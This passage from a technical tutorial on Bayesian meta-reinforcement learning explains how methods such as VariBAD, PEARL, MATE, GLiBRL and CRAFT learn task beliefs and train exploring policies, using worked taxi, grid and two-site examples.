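The objectives in the previous section all require a belief about the task. This belief could be computed by hand in the taxi example, but not for a robot arm that has to handle unfamiliar doors and drawers. The arm's designer can usually run it in many training tasks, however, and use the results to train a neural network that turns the arm's experience in a new task into a belief.

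### Learning from task labels

In a simulator, the designer knows which task the agent is in, even though the agent does not. Humplik and colleagues use this knowledge during training. Their belief network takes the history $\tau_{:t}$, meaning the states, actions and rewards up to step $t$, and outputs a probability $q(w \mid \tau_{:t})$ for each task $w$. Training maximises the average log-probability that the network gives to the true task:

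$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,\tau}\big[\log q(w \mid \tau_{:t})\big].$$

The true posterior maximises this score. In the taxi example, among training days that start with an on-time trip through the centre, about 46% are clear. If the network outputs $q$ for "clear" after such a trip, its average score is $0.46 \log q + 0.54 \log(1-q)$, which peaks at $q = 0.46$. The network therefore learns the same belief that Bayes' rule gives, without being given the probability of an on-time trip on either kind of day.

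The agent needs labels only during training, but the designer must then have a usable description of every task, and a poor description limits what the belief can represent. VariBAD, the 2019 method mentioned earlier, learns its own description.

### VariBAD's encoder and decoder

VariBAD describes a task by a latent variable $m$, a short vector of numbers that appears nowhere in the data. One reward model and one transition model serve all tasks, and only $m$ differs between them:

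$$R_i(r \mid s, a, s') \approx R(r \mid s, a, s';\, m_i), \qquad T_i(s' \mid s, a) \approx T(s' \mid s, a;\, m_i).$$

A full reward or transition function can have millions of parameters, so keeping a belief about $m$ is much easier. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, $m$ has five components, and an agent searches a grid of 25 cells for a hidden goal. The agent gets +1 on each step at the goal and −0.1 on each step elsewhere.

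The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the experience one step at a time and carries a summary forward. After each step, it outputs a mean and a variance for every component of $m$. These define a Gaussian distribution $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, which is the approximate belief. The policy receives the current state and these means and variances, so it can act differently when the agent is unsure about the task.

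The decoder takes a sample of $m$ from the belief and predicts the reward and next state at every step of the trial, given the state and action at that step. Because training uses recordings of whole trials, the decoder can also predict steps that the encoder has not yet seen. An encoder trained only to reproduce the past could store the history without inferring what it implies. To support predictions of later rewards, the belief has to cover cells the agent has not visited. In the trained grid agent, the decoder predicted no reward for visited cells and some chance of reward elsewhere. Once the agent found the goal, the belief's variances fell close to zero.

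Only the encoder and the policy run in a new task, both with fixed parameters.

### The training loss, term by term

Ideally, training would maximise the log-probability of the observed states and rewards given the actions. This requires an integral over every possible $m$, which is intractable, so VariBAD maximises a lower bound on it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For a belief formed at step $t$,

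$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}) \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p(m)\big)}_{\text{change from the prior}}.$$

The bound follows from writing the probability on the left as an average of $p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\,p(m)/q_\phi(m)$ over $m \sim q_\phi$. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives the right-hand side.

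The reconstruction term scores the decoder's predictions, and splits into one part for each step:

$$\log p(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{H^+-1} \big[\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, m) + \log p(r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\big].$$

It is high when samples from the belief lead to accurate predictions.

The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the prior over $m$ and is zero when they are equal. For a single component with prior mean 0 and variance 1, a belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has a divergence of $-\ln \sigma + (\sigma^2 + \mu^2)/2 - 1/2$. A belief with mean 1 and variance 0.25 therefore has a divergence of 0.69 + 0.625 − 0.5, or about 0.82. Moving from the prior to this belief raises the bound only if it improves the expected log-probability of the trial by more than 0.82. The KL term thus discourages the encoder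 from narrowing the belief without evidence.

VariBAD sums the bound over all steps $t$, or over a random sample of them in long trials. With a fixed standard normal prior, a belief that had settled at mean 1 and variance 0.25 would add a KL term of 0.82 at every step. VariBAD instead starts with a standard normal prior and then uses the previous belief, $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})$, as the prior at step $t$, so the KL term is zero unless the belief changes. In the 2021 journal version, Zintgraf and colleagues compare this method to Bayesian filtering, in which each posterior becomes the next prior, and report that it worked better than using a fixed prior.

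The match with Bayes' rule is only approximate. Bayes' rule multiplies the previous posterior by the probability of the newest observation, whereas VariBAD's loss scores the whole trial again at every step. Earlier evidence is therefore counted in both the reconstruction term and the prior.

### Keeping the policy's gradient out of the encoder

The complete objective combines the return $J$ with the bound:

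$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\Big[J(\psi, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+} \mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi, \theta)\Big],$$

where $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the encoder, decoder and policy. Because the policy takes the belief as an input, the gradient of the return could also change the encoder. VariBAD usually blocks it and trains the encoder on the bound alone. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, this makes training much faster, removes the need to tune $\lambda$, and stops the two gradients interfering with each other. It also lets them train the encoder on a large store of old trials while the policy learns only from recent ones.

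Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, give further reasons to block policy gradients from the encoder. These gradients are noisy, and they can push the encoder to record whatever suits the current policy instead of lasting facts about the task. But the evidence for blocking them is mixed. When Zintgraf and colleagues let gradients from both losses through, performance improved slightly in some environments and got worse in others, depending on how they weighted the losses.

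A separate encoder also has the disadvantage of learning whatever helps the decoder, whether or not it affects the return. In the earlier robot cook example, an encoder that has to predict camera images would learn about the decorations on the kitchen wall as well as the contents of the cabinets.

A designer can instead remove the decoder and the bound and train the recurrent network on the return alone. Duan and colleagues and, independently, Wang and colleagues introduced this method, RL², in 2016. Zintgraf and colleagues cite theory by Ortega and colleagues (2019) and experiments by Mikulik and colleagues (2020) showing that agents trained this way also approximate Bayes-optimal agents. An explicit belief is therefore not essential for good average return, but a designer can inspect one, and the tail objectives in the previous section need a distribution over tasks.

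### Multiplying Gaussian factors

In the exact formula for the belief, each transition contributes one factor to a product, so the order of the transitions does not matter. A recurrent encoder has to learn this. PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds it in. A network turns each transition $x_i$ into a Gaussian factor over the latent variable, and the belief is the product of the factors. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, show that the result is another Gaussian, with

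$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose two transitions give factors with means 2 and 1 and variances 1 and 0.5. Their precisions, the inverses of the variances, are 1 and 2. The belief's precision is their sum, 3, so its variance is 1/3. Its mean is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/3 = 4/3, which is closer to the mean of the more precise factor.

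Order independence is useful with training algorithms that reuse old experience in random batches, such as soft actor-critic (SAC). Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), need fresh experience from the current policy. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) cites an experiment by Rakelly and colleagues in which performance fell sharply when they combined SAC with a recurrent encoder.

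They also identify a flaw in multiplying factors. If each factor is the posterior after one transition, it already contains the prior, and a product of $N$ factors counts the prior $N$ times. To give the right answer, each factor has to equal

$$p(m)^{1/N - 1}\; p(m \mid x_i),$$

which depends on $N$. A network that sees one transition at a time does not know $N$, so it has no fixed target to learn.

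Suppose the prior has precision 1 and each transition adds 1. After ten transitions, the correct precision is 11. Each posterior after a single transition has precision 2, so the product of ten such posteriors has precision 20. The resulting belief is too confident, with a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.09.

### Adding up transition embeddings

MATE (May 2026) also ignores order, but without assuming that the belief is Gaussian. A network $E$ turns each transition into a vector, or embedding, and the agent's memory is the sum

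$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} E(x_i).$$

PEARL's product is a special case in which the embedding contains $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ and $1/\sigma_i^2$. In MATE, the policy network takes the sum as input and can learn any correction that the prior requires. Updating the memory takes one addition per step, while a transformer must attend to a growing history.

Hwang and colleagues prove that a sum can hold enough information for an optimal policy if that policy is continuous and the embedding is large enough. If each transition has $n$ numbers and an episode has at most $T$ steps, $2nT + 1$ components are enough. With 50 numbers per transition and 200 steps, that would be 20,001 components. Their locomotion agents used a hidden size of 256, so the proof does not guarantee that this is large enough.

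Because the sum grows over time, MATE rescales it to a fixed length after adding a learned offset. Without the offset, seeing a transition once would give the same memory as seeing it twice, so the memory would not reflect how much evidence the agent had.

The experiments compared MATE with a recurrent network and a transformer of similar size. On locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, all three performed about equally well. On ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, MATE learned faster and earned higher returns. Hwang and colleagues used three random seeds and evaluated only on ML10's ten training tasks, not its five test tasks.

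The experiments also used mazes in which the agent has to remember a hint about the goal along corridors of 200 to 600 steps. When the agent received the hint automatically, MATE and the transformer both reached the optimal return at every length. When it had to find the hint itself, MATE kept its performance and the transformer did worse. These results are from the better of two runs, so they show what each design can achieve more than how reliably it does so.

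Like RL², MATE learns from the return alone. Its memory can serve as a belief, but training doesn't make it readable as a probability distribution over tasks. A designer who needs the tail of that distribution would have to train another network to extract the distribution from the memory. MATE's memory also ignores the order of transitions, which is only valid if the task stays fixed and the agent sees the full state. If a robot's motor wears out halfway through a trial, for example, it matters which transitions came last.

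### Exact updates with a linear model

GLiBRL (You and Kurniawati, December 2025) avoids the approximate encoder by simplifying the task model. A neural network, shared across tasks, turns each transition into a vector of features. GLiBRL models the reward in each task as a weighted sum of these features plus Gaussian noise, and models the next state in a similar way. The weights are the task's unknown parameters.

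With a suitable prior, Bayes' rule has an exact solution. Let $C$ contain the features of the observed transitions, one row each, and let $\mathbf{r}$ contain the rewards. If the prior on the weights has mean $M$ and precision $\Xi$, measured relative to the noise, then the posterior has

$$\Xi' = C^\top C + \Xi, \qquad M' = \Xi'^{-1}\big(C^\top \mathbf{r} + \Xi M\big).$$

Suppose a single weight has prior mean 0 and precision 1. A transition with feature 2 and reward 3 raises the precision to 5 and the mean to 6/5 = 1.2. Another with feature 1 and reward 1 raises the precision to 6 and lowers the mean to (1 + 5 × 1.2)/6, or about 1.17. Processing the two transitions in the opposite order gives the same final precision and mean.

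GLiBRL also infers the size of the noise, which earlier methods of this kind assumed was known. The probability of the training data has an exact formula, so gradient descent can train the features to maximize it rather than a lower bound on it.

In MuJoCo tests, GLiBRL with SAC matched or beat VariBAD, RL² and a transformer method with a tenth of the training steps, and its returns were up to 1.5 times as high. Those methods used PPO, which generally needs more data than SAC, so the gap does not come from the belief alone. PEARL is a fairer comparison because it also used SAC, and You and Kurniawati report that GLiBRL's returns were up to 1.8 times as high as PEARL's.

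On Meta-World, both GLiBRL and VariBAD used PPO. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of the methods tested on both ML10 and ML45, which has 45 training tasks. But on ML10, MAML, an older method that adapts its parameters by gradient steps in each new task, had a slightly better average rank across tasks (2.25 against GLiBRL's 2.50).

GLiBRL computes an exact posterior, but its policy receives only the posterior means. In experiments by You and Kurniawati, adding the covariances, which express the uncertainty, made training very unstable. GLiBRL also rescales the means to roughly unit length, which improved results considerably but removes a clue about the amount of evidence. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean usually starts small and grows as data arrive. The policy therefore has little direct information about how sure the agent is, which it needs to decide whether to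 explore.

### Leaving out the actions

Soufi Enavati and colleagues' method, CRAFT (December 2025), infers the task from states and rewards without using actions. One part of a transformer processes the states, another processes the rewards, and the network combines the results to output a mean and variance for a five-dimensional latent variable. As in VariBAD, the policy receives both the mean and the variance, and its gradient does not reach the encoder. The encoder could also learn from recordings that contain no actions, such as human demonstrations.

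Their main reason for leaving out actions is to make the belief independent of the policy. In general, it has the opposite effect. In the exact formula for the belief, the policy cancels out only because the history includes the actions. When the actions are missing, the probability of the next state becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau_{:t})\, T(s' \mid s, a, w),$$

and the policy $\pi$ no longer cancels. Suppose a racing car slows down a little. Light braking on a dry track or hard braking on a slippery one could both explain it, and without the action, the belief depends on how hard the driver usually brakes.

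Soufi Enavati and colleagues assume that this ambiguity is small, because the change of state reveals most of what the action did. They argue that this holds in Meta-World, where a controller carries out high-level movement commands. The assumption would be poor for tasks that differ mainly in how the agent's actions work.

Lee, Cho and Sung (2023) extend VariBAD with SDVT, which divides tasks into subtasks and also trains the policy on imagined combinations of these subtasks. The table gives the average success rates they report on ML10.

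| Method | Ten training tasks | Five test tasks | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| CRAFT with a state decoder | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| SDVT | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| VariBAD | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

CRAFT clearly beats VariBAD here but performs about as well as SDVT, which does better on new tasks. The version that also predicts the next state did worse than the one that predicts only rewards, so training the latent variable to predict more of the environment does not always help. All the methods do much worse on the test tasks, where the training distribution gives them little basis for a belief.

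### How a learned belief can fail

In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the same distribution whatever the agent has seen. The KL term is then zero, and the decoder ignores $m$ and predicts the average over tasks. This can happen when the average is already a good prediction. In a large grid with one goal, for example, "no reward" is correct almost everywhere, so early in training, information about the goal's location barely improves the decoder's predictions.

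An agent with a collapsed belief does not adapt to its task, and its decoder's predictions do not change after informative rewards. In VariBAD, a near-zero KL term alone is not a reliable sign of collapse. The term measures the change from the previous belief, so it is also near zero when the agent has correctly settled on a task. A designer should check whether the latent means differ between tasks at the end of a trial.

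A common remedy is to give the KL term less weight. Soufi Enavati and colleagues use a weight of 0.1, compared with 10 for predicted rewards and 200 for predicted states in the version that includes them. But if the weight is too small, the encoder can narrow the belief without good evidence.

The amortisation gap comes from using one encoder for every history. For a given history, it is the difference between the bound at the best possible mean and variance and the bound at the encoder's output. To measure it, a designer can start from the encoder's output and adjust the mean and variance by gradient ascent. If the bound rises substantially, a larger encoder or more training may help. Running the same adjustment in a new task is slower than a single encoder pass and requires keeping the decoder.

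You and Kurniawati cite both problems as reasons to replace variational methods with exact updates. Their comparisons of returns and success rates are consistent with this, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding each problem. Exact updates also depend on the model being right. If the goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, the true belief has two peaks, which a single Gaussian over the weights may not represent.

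Overconfidence is harder to notice, because the belief still responds to evidence. It can come from multiplying in the prior too often, as above, and also from training the encoder to predict the future. Suppose $m$ has only two values, clear and congested, and the decoder already knows the correct on-time probabilities. The training days have ten trips, all through the centre. After a late first trip, the correct probability of a clear day is 0.125, and the chance that each later trip is on time is 0.45. The value $q$ that maximises VariBAD's bound satisfies

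$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.125}{0.875} + 9\left[0.45 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.55 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}\right] \approx -4.58,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.01$. The nine trips that have not happened yet count as if they were evidence, and on average they favour the task that is already more likely.

In practice, VariBAD can avoid much of this error because it learns what $m$ means. One value of $m$ can stand for "probably congested", with the decoder predicting an on-time probability of 0.45. The variance of $m$ is then a poor guide to the agent's confidence, and the decoder's predictions are a better one. In the grid experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues found that these predictions were slightly too high but close to the correct probabilities. Training on task labels avoids the problem because the true posterior maximises the score used in that training.

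An overconfident belief can make a tail objective ineffective. A bad task with a true probability of 0.125 should fill the whole tail at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the encoder assigns that task a probability of 0.01, it makes up only a tenth of the tail, and the agent plans mostly for better tasks.

### When stored data cannot tell tasks apart

All the methods above can collect their own training data. In offline meta-RL, the designer must rely on stored data, often from separate agents that each learned one task. Dorfman and colleagues (2021) adapted VariBAD to this setting and found that such data can leave the belief undetermined, a problem they call MDP ambiguity.

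Suppose the reward is at the left end of a corridor in one task and at the right end in another, and the data for each task come from an agent that had already learned where to go. The data then contain only rewarded walks, to the left in the first task and to the right in the second. A single task with rewards at both ends could produce the same data. More data from these agents would not rule that out, because they never walk to the wrong end.

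The stored actions also mislead the encoder. Suppose the agents that collected the data walked towards their own goal 95% of the time. An encoder trained on these data will assign probability 0.95 to the left task as soon as an agent walks left, before any reward arrives. That is correct for the agents that collected the data, because their choices depended on knowing the task. A new agent does not know its task, so its choice of direction is no evidence about the task, and its belief should stay at 0.5. With this encoder, it will instead expect a reward in whichever direction it walks. Leaving out the actions, as CRAFT does, would not fix this, because the states show the direction just as clearly.

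A designer can recognise the problem when the belief becomes confident before the agent has seen anything that distinguishes the tasks. For tasks that differ only in their rewards, Dorfman and colleagues fix this by relabelling the data. They take a walk to the right, replace its rewards with what it would have earned in the left task, which is nothing, and add the relabelled walk to the left task's data. After enough relabelling, both tasks' data contain the same walks and differ only in the rewards, so the encoder has to rely on the rewards.

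Relabelling requires the reward function of each training task. It does not work when tasks differ in their transitions, because the recorded states would have been different in another task. The designer then needs new data, for example from running each stored policy in several training tasks.

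## Training a policy that acts on its belief

An encoder like VariBAD's gives the agent a belief about its task, but the agent still has to learn how to act on that belief, which it does by trial and error over many training tasks. If the objective counts reward over the whole learning period, the agent can learn to explore without any separate instruction to do so.

### How exploration comes out of the return

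VariBAD's policy network takes the current state and the belief and outputs a probability for each action. Training makes an action more likely if high returns tend to follow it. In its basic form, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a_t \mid s_t, b_t) \sum_{k=t}^{H^+-1} \gamma^k r_{k+1}\Big].$$

The inner sum runs past the end of the current episode to the end of the trial. An action that reveals the task in the first episode therefore gets credit for better choices in later episodes. In principle, the designer does not need to add an exploration bonus, because the return already includes the value of information.

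Over three trips in a day, the taxi in the earlier example does slightly better on average by trying the centre first than by staying on the ring road, so training on the day's total favours the centre. If the inner sum ended after each trip, only the centre's lower odds would count, and the taxi would never explore. The return, like the belief, has to carry over between episodes and reset only when the task changes.

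Even with the right objective, the training signal can be weak. The two plans differ by 0.019 trips on average, while the total for a single day has a standard deviation of almost 0.9. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 17,000 training days under each plan. Exploration is easiest to learn when the information gained increases the return by a lot compared with the return's random variation.

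### Searching for a hidden goal

Zintgraf and colleagues' grid experiment compares a trained policy with the exact optimum. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of the 25-cell grid described earlier, and the goal can be in any cell except those around the start. An episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the start and the goal stays in place. Each extra step of searching lowers the agent's total reward by 1.1, the difference between the rewards at the goal and elsewhere.

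Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD on trials of four episodes and tested it on trials of six, using 20 random seeds. They compared it with three hand-coded agents: one that was given the goal, one that followed the Bayes-optimal search, and one that used posterior sampling. Averaged over all goal positions, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well from the second episode onward as the agent that was given the goal. VariBAD did so from the third episode, and the posterior-sampling agent needed all six.

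Fifteen steps are too few to check every possible cell, so the agent has to plan its first episode with the second in mind. The Bayes-optimal agent leaves unchecked only cells that lie on a shortest route from the start, so it can check them in the second episode without a detour. VariBAD learned an exactly Bayes-optimal search in 4 of the 20 runs. In the other 16 it came close, but left some cells unchecked that required a detour.

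RL², which trains a recurrent network on the return alone, also came close to the optimum but did not reach it in any run. Its training trials lasted four episodes, and its performance dropped after the fourth, while VariBAD's did not. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that RL²'s memory of 128 numbers became unstable, while VariBAD's belief had settled on the goal and no longer changed.

### Why posterior sampling wastes steps

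A posterior-sampling agent draws one task from its belief and follows the optimal policy for that task. After an episode, or some other fixed period, it updates the belief and draws again. In the grid, it draws a possible goal, takes the shortest route there and, if the goal isn't there, draws another. It often crosses cells it has already checked, because its route depends only on the goal it has drawn.

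A second experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues shows more clearly how posterior sampling slows exploration. The goal lies on a semicircle of radius 1, and the agent gets a reward signal only within 0.2 of it. The Bayes-optimal agent walks along the arc until it finds the signal. An agent that visits one point on the arc per episode checks about 0.4 of the arc's 3.14 length each time. Even if these stretches never overlap, it needs about eight visits to cover the arc, or 4.5 on average to find the goal. PEARL, which explores by posterior sampling, took many more episodes than VariBAD to find the goal.

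Some useful actions are not optimal in any task, so posterior sampling never takes them. In the earlier example B, the agent can take a test that shows which of two options is right but reduces its return by 7. An agent that knew the answer would have no reason to take the test, so a posterior-sampling agent never does, however small the reduction. It also commits to the less likely option whenever it samples the task in which that option is right. It chooses correctly with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which gives a mean return of 1.6. Always committing to the likelier option gives 4, and testing first gives 3.

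Posterior sampling also does not account for how much time is left. On the last trip of the day, a taxi using it would still take the centre with probability 0.3, although it could no longer use what it learned. Over three trips it would average about 1.633 on-time arrivals, fewer than a taxi that never explored.

Simulated locomotion shows a similar pattern. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' tests, a two-legged "half-cheetah" must run forwards or backwards, and the rewards soon show which. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL stayed with its sampled direction and could run the wrong way for two episodes. Across six locomotion environments, it performed well only from the third episode. However, PEARL was trained to perform well after three to five episodes, so the comparison partly reflects the methods' different training objectives.

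### Why designers still use posterior sampling

A posterior-sampling agent only needs policies for known tasks, which are much easier to learn than a policy for every combination of state and belief. These policies can also be useful on tasks outside the range in which a belief-conditioned policy has learned to explore. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses posterior sampling for such tasks.

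MetaBFM builds on behaviour foundation models, which learn from experience without reward labels to pursue many possible objectives. Such a model learns a vector of features $\phi(s)$ for each state and a policy for each vector $z$, trained to maximise the reward $\phi(s)^\top z$. Given a new reward function, the agent looks for the $z$ for which $\phi(s)^\top z$ best fits the rewards, then follows the matching policy. Researchers call this zero-shot RL because the policy needs no further training. Its usual form requires a large set of states labelled with the new rewards.

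MetaBFM collects this information while acting. It keeps a Gaussian belief about $z$, updates it by Bayesian linear regression, and draws a new $z$ from it at every step. Grigsby and colleagues call this Thompson sampling, the term for posterior sampling in bandit problems. In preliminary experiments, it performed about as well as an optimistic rule, which favours tasks that could turn out well. They chose Thompson sampling because it scales better to long trials.

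The assumed noise in the rewards, $\sigma$, controls how quickly the draws settle. With a single feature and a prior precision of 1, the precision of the belief is

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi(s_i)^2.$$

If $\phi = 1$ throughout, doubling the precision takes 100 observations when $\sigma = 10$ and 25 when $\sigma = 5$. On the training tasks of ML45, the robot-arm benchmark, a small $\sigma$ made the agent settle early and stop improving. Values between 5 and 10 made performance worse in the second episode but allowed steady improvement over 25 episodes.

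Thompson sampling does not plan what to find out, so MetaBFM also learns to explore and to follow rewards directly. Its policy maximises a weighted sum of two value estimates,

$$(1-u)\,Q_{\text{sampled}} + u\,Q_{\text{mixed}}.$$

The first is the value of an action under the sampled $z$. The second comes from rewards of the form $(1-v)\,r_{\text{novelty}} + v\,r_{\text{task}}$, where the novelty reward falls as the agent sees more of the environment during a trial. The policy receives $u$ and $v$ as inputs and trains on many values of both, so the designer can change them at test time:

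| Setting | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| $u = 0$, $v = 0$ | Infers the objective by Thompson sampling |
| $u = 1$, $v = 0$ | Explores |
| $u = 1$, $v = 1$ | Acts as an ordinary meta-RL agent |

A designer can start with a high $u$ and lower it over the trial. In a small grid with sparse rewards, agents that explored first in this way did better than an agent that used Thompson sampling throughout. But the designer has to choose when exploration stops, whereas a Bayes-optimal policy would determine this from its belief and the time left. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system may need validation tasks or a rule applied at run time to choose the settings.

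They tested the combination on goals that training had left out. In a navigation task with an unknown wind, no training goal was in the upper-left quadrant. On goals in that quadrant, Thompson sampling clearly outperformed ordinary meta-RL and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although each training trial had only three. In another test, a simulated walker trained in 10,000 different bodies, with rewards only for walking forwards. Ordinary meta-RL failed to adapt to rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, while Thompson sampling made steady progress on all three. Thompson sampling was noticeably weaker than meta-RL on ordinary walking.

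These results suggest using the belief-conditioned policy for objectives like those in training and Thompson sampling for unfamiliar ones. However, MetaBFM failed in both settings on ML45's five held-out tasks. It learned to reach hidden targets in all 50 environments, but Grigsby and colleagues chose those targets from places the agent had visited while exploring. The Meta-World results come from a single training run because of the computation required, and the others come from at least three. Each run took 12 to 36 hours on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 GPU.

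### How the training horizon changes the policy

Example C shows how the number of episodes in the objective changes what the agent learns. In each episode, the agent can visit one of two sites. The known site always gives a reward of 4. The new site gives 10 on every visit in a quarter of tasks and nothing in the rest, so the agent can tell which kind of task it is in after one visit. The last column below assumes that the agent tries the new site first and then chooses the better site in every later episode.

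| Episodes scored | Known site only | New site first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 |

An agent scored on one episode learns to visit the known site, and an agent scored on three learns to try the new one first. Both keep these habits if the trial length changes after training. The first agent, run for three episodes, keeps visiting the known site and earns 12 instead of 13.5. The second, run for one episode, tries the new site and earns 2.5 instead of 4. A designer should therefore train with the number of episodes the agent will have in use. If that number varies, the policy also needs the time left as an input, since the same belief can call for different actions early and late in a trial.

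Discounting can shorten the effective horizon without the designer noticing. In trials made up of 15-step episodes, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces a reward three episodes later to about 10% of its value, while a factor of 0.99 reduces it to about 64%. A policy trained with the lower factor may not explore, even though its trials are long enough for exploration to increase total reward.

The episode count also matters when comparing published results. Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD on the return over two episodes of Meta-World's ML1 benchmark, where the robot arm has to find an unknown target position for a single skill. It succeeded every time at reaching and pushing, even in the first episode, which included the steps it spent exploring. The best earlier success rates they cite were 48% for reaching and 87% for pushing, both after ten episodes of adaptation.

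### When training never discovers exploration

The result was very different for the third ML1 skill, picking up an object and placing it at the target. VariBAD's success rate averaged 29% over 20 seeds, of which six learned the skill and 14 learned nothing. If those 14 had no successes, the other six must have succeeded about 97% of the time on average.

Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the agent explored too little during meta-training to learn how to adapt. Exploration during meta-training is a separate problem from exploring a new task at test time. During meta-training, the policy has to discover both how to explore a task and how to use the results.

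Example C shows why this is difficult. Suppose an untrained policy tries the new site and finds that it pays 10, but in each later episode goes back there only with probability $q$. Otherwise it visits the known site, as it also does when the new site pays nothing. Its expected return over three episodes is

$$0.25\,\big[10 + 2\,(10q + 4(1-q))\big] + 0.75 \times 8 = 10.5 + 3q.$$

Visiting only the known site gives a return of 12, and exploration increases the return only if $q$ is above 0.5. At $q = 0$, exploration lowers the return by 1.5, so training makes the agent explore less. The agent then has fewer chances to learn to go back to a good site, so $q$ may never rise. Training can settle on a policy that visits only the known site, even though the best policy explores. The encoder has the same problem, because it cannot learn to recognise a difference between tasks if the agent never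 observes that difference.

One remedy is to reward exploration directly until the agent has learned to use what it finds. Zintgraf and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), introduced HyperX, which adds bonuses during meta-training for reaching novel hyper-states, which are combinations of the ordinary state and the belief. In the grid, an agent visits all 25 cells within a few trials, so a bonus for new cells would run out quickly. But there are many more combinations of a cell and a set of excluded goals, and the agent has to search systematically to reach most of them.

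In example C, a bonus of just over 1.5 for trying the new site would make exploration worthwhile even at $q = 0$. The agent would then collect the experience it needs to learn to go back to good sites. Once $q$ is above 0.5, exploration is worthwhile without the bonus. Keeping the bonus would distort the policy, because an agent with only one episode would explore and lose 1.5 in real return. The designer should therefore reduce the bonus to zero before training ends and check that the agent still explores.

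First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and rewards the first for gathering information that improves the second one's return. In example C, the exploiting policy trains on many histories that include a visit to the new site, so it can learn to go back whenever the visit gave a reward of 10. Its expected return in the next episode is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, compared with 4 if the exploring policy had visited the known site. Training rewards the exploring policy for this gain and does not penalise it for the immediate loss.

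Running the exploring policy for one episode and the exploiting policy for two gives 2.5 + 2 × 5.5 = 13.5, the same as the best single policy. Using two policies works well when exploration and exploitation can happen in separate episodes. It is less suitable when an agent should do both at once, as when a taxi learns about traffic while earning fares. The exploring policy's reward also leaves out the task reward lost during exploration, so the policy may give up a lot of task reward to learn something that the agent could have learned while losing little.

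Changing the training tasks can sometimes help too. In the pick-and-place task, Zintgraf and colleagues found that extending episodes from 150 to 200 steps reduced the problem somewhat. A designer should look at each training run separately, because an average over runs can make a method that usually fails seem to partly work.

### Planning with a learned belief

A trained policy chooses each action in a single pass through a network. An agent that also has a model of how its belief will change can instead simulate several possible futures before it acts. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of planning with a belief learned in much the same way as VariBAD's.

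The planner uses sequential Monte Carlo, a method that represents many possibilities by a limited number of samples, called particles. Each particle here is an imagined future that starts from the agent's current state and belief. At each step, the planner:

1. samples an action from the policy, and a reward and next state from the learned model;
2. updates the particle's belief as if the agent had really observed them;
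3. gives the particle more weight if its reward and its estimated future value are high, and corrects for errors in the learned belief;
4. draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, so that promising futures get more copies.

Each particle's weight includes the exponential of its reward. If two particles differ only in their latest rewards, 1 and 0, their weights are in the ratio $e : 1$, so the first gets about 73% of their combined weight. After a fixed number of steps, the first actions of the surviving particles give an improved distribution over the current action. The agent acts on this distribution, and the policy network is trained to reproduce it, so the next round of planning starts from a better policy.

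The second step lets the planner value information, which a planner with a fixed belief cannot do. In the taxi example, a particle that takes the centre and arrives on time can later choose differently from one that arrives late. De Vries and colleagues point out that an earlier method that added planning to VariBAD did not update the belief within its simulations.

Alternating between planning and learning provably leads to a Bayes-optimal policy if the agent solves both steps exactly. In practice it solves neither exactly, because the planner uses few particles and looks only a few steps ahead, and the belief and the environment model are learned approximations.

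Their experiments used two small problems with 30 seeds each. In the first, the agent searched a grid for a hidden goal over six episodes of ten steps. In the second, it had 20 attempts to find inputs that gave high values of an unknown function. Planning budgets in the grid ranged from 8 particles with one step of lookahead to 32 particles with four steps. Larger budgets improved performance there considerably, but the experiment does not separate the effect of more particles from that of longer lookahead.

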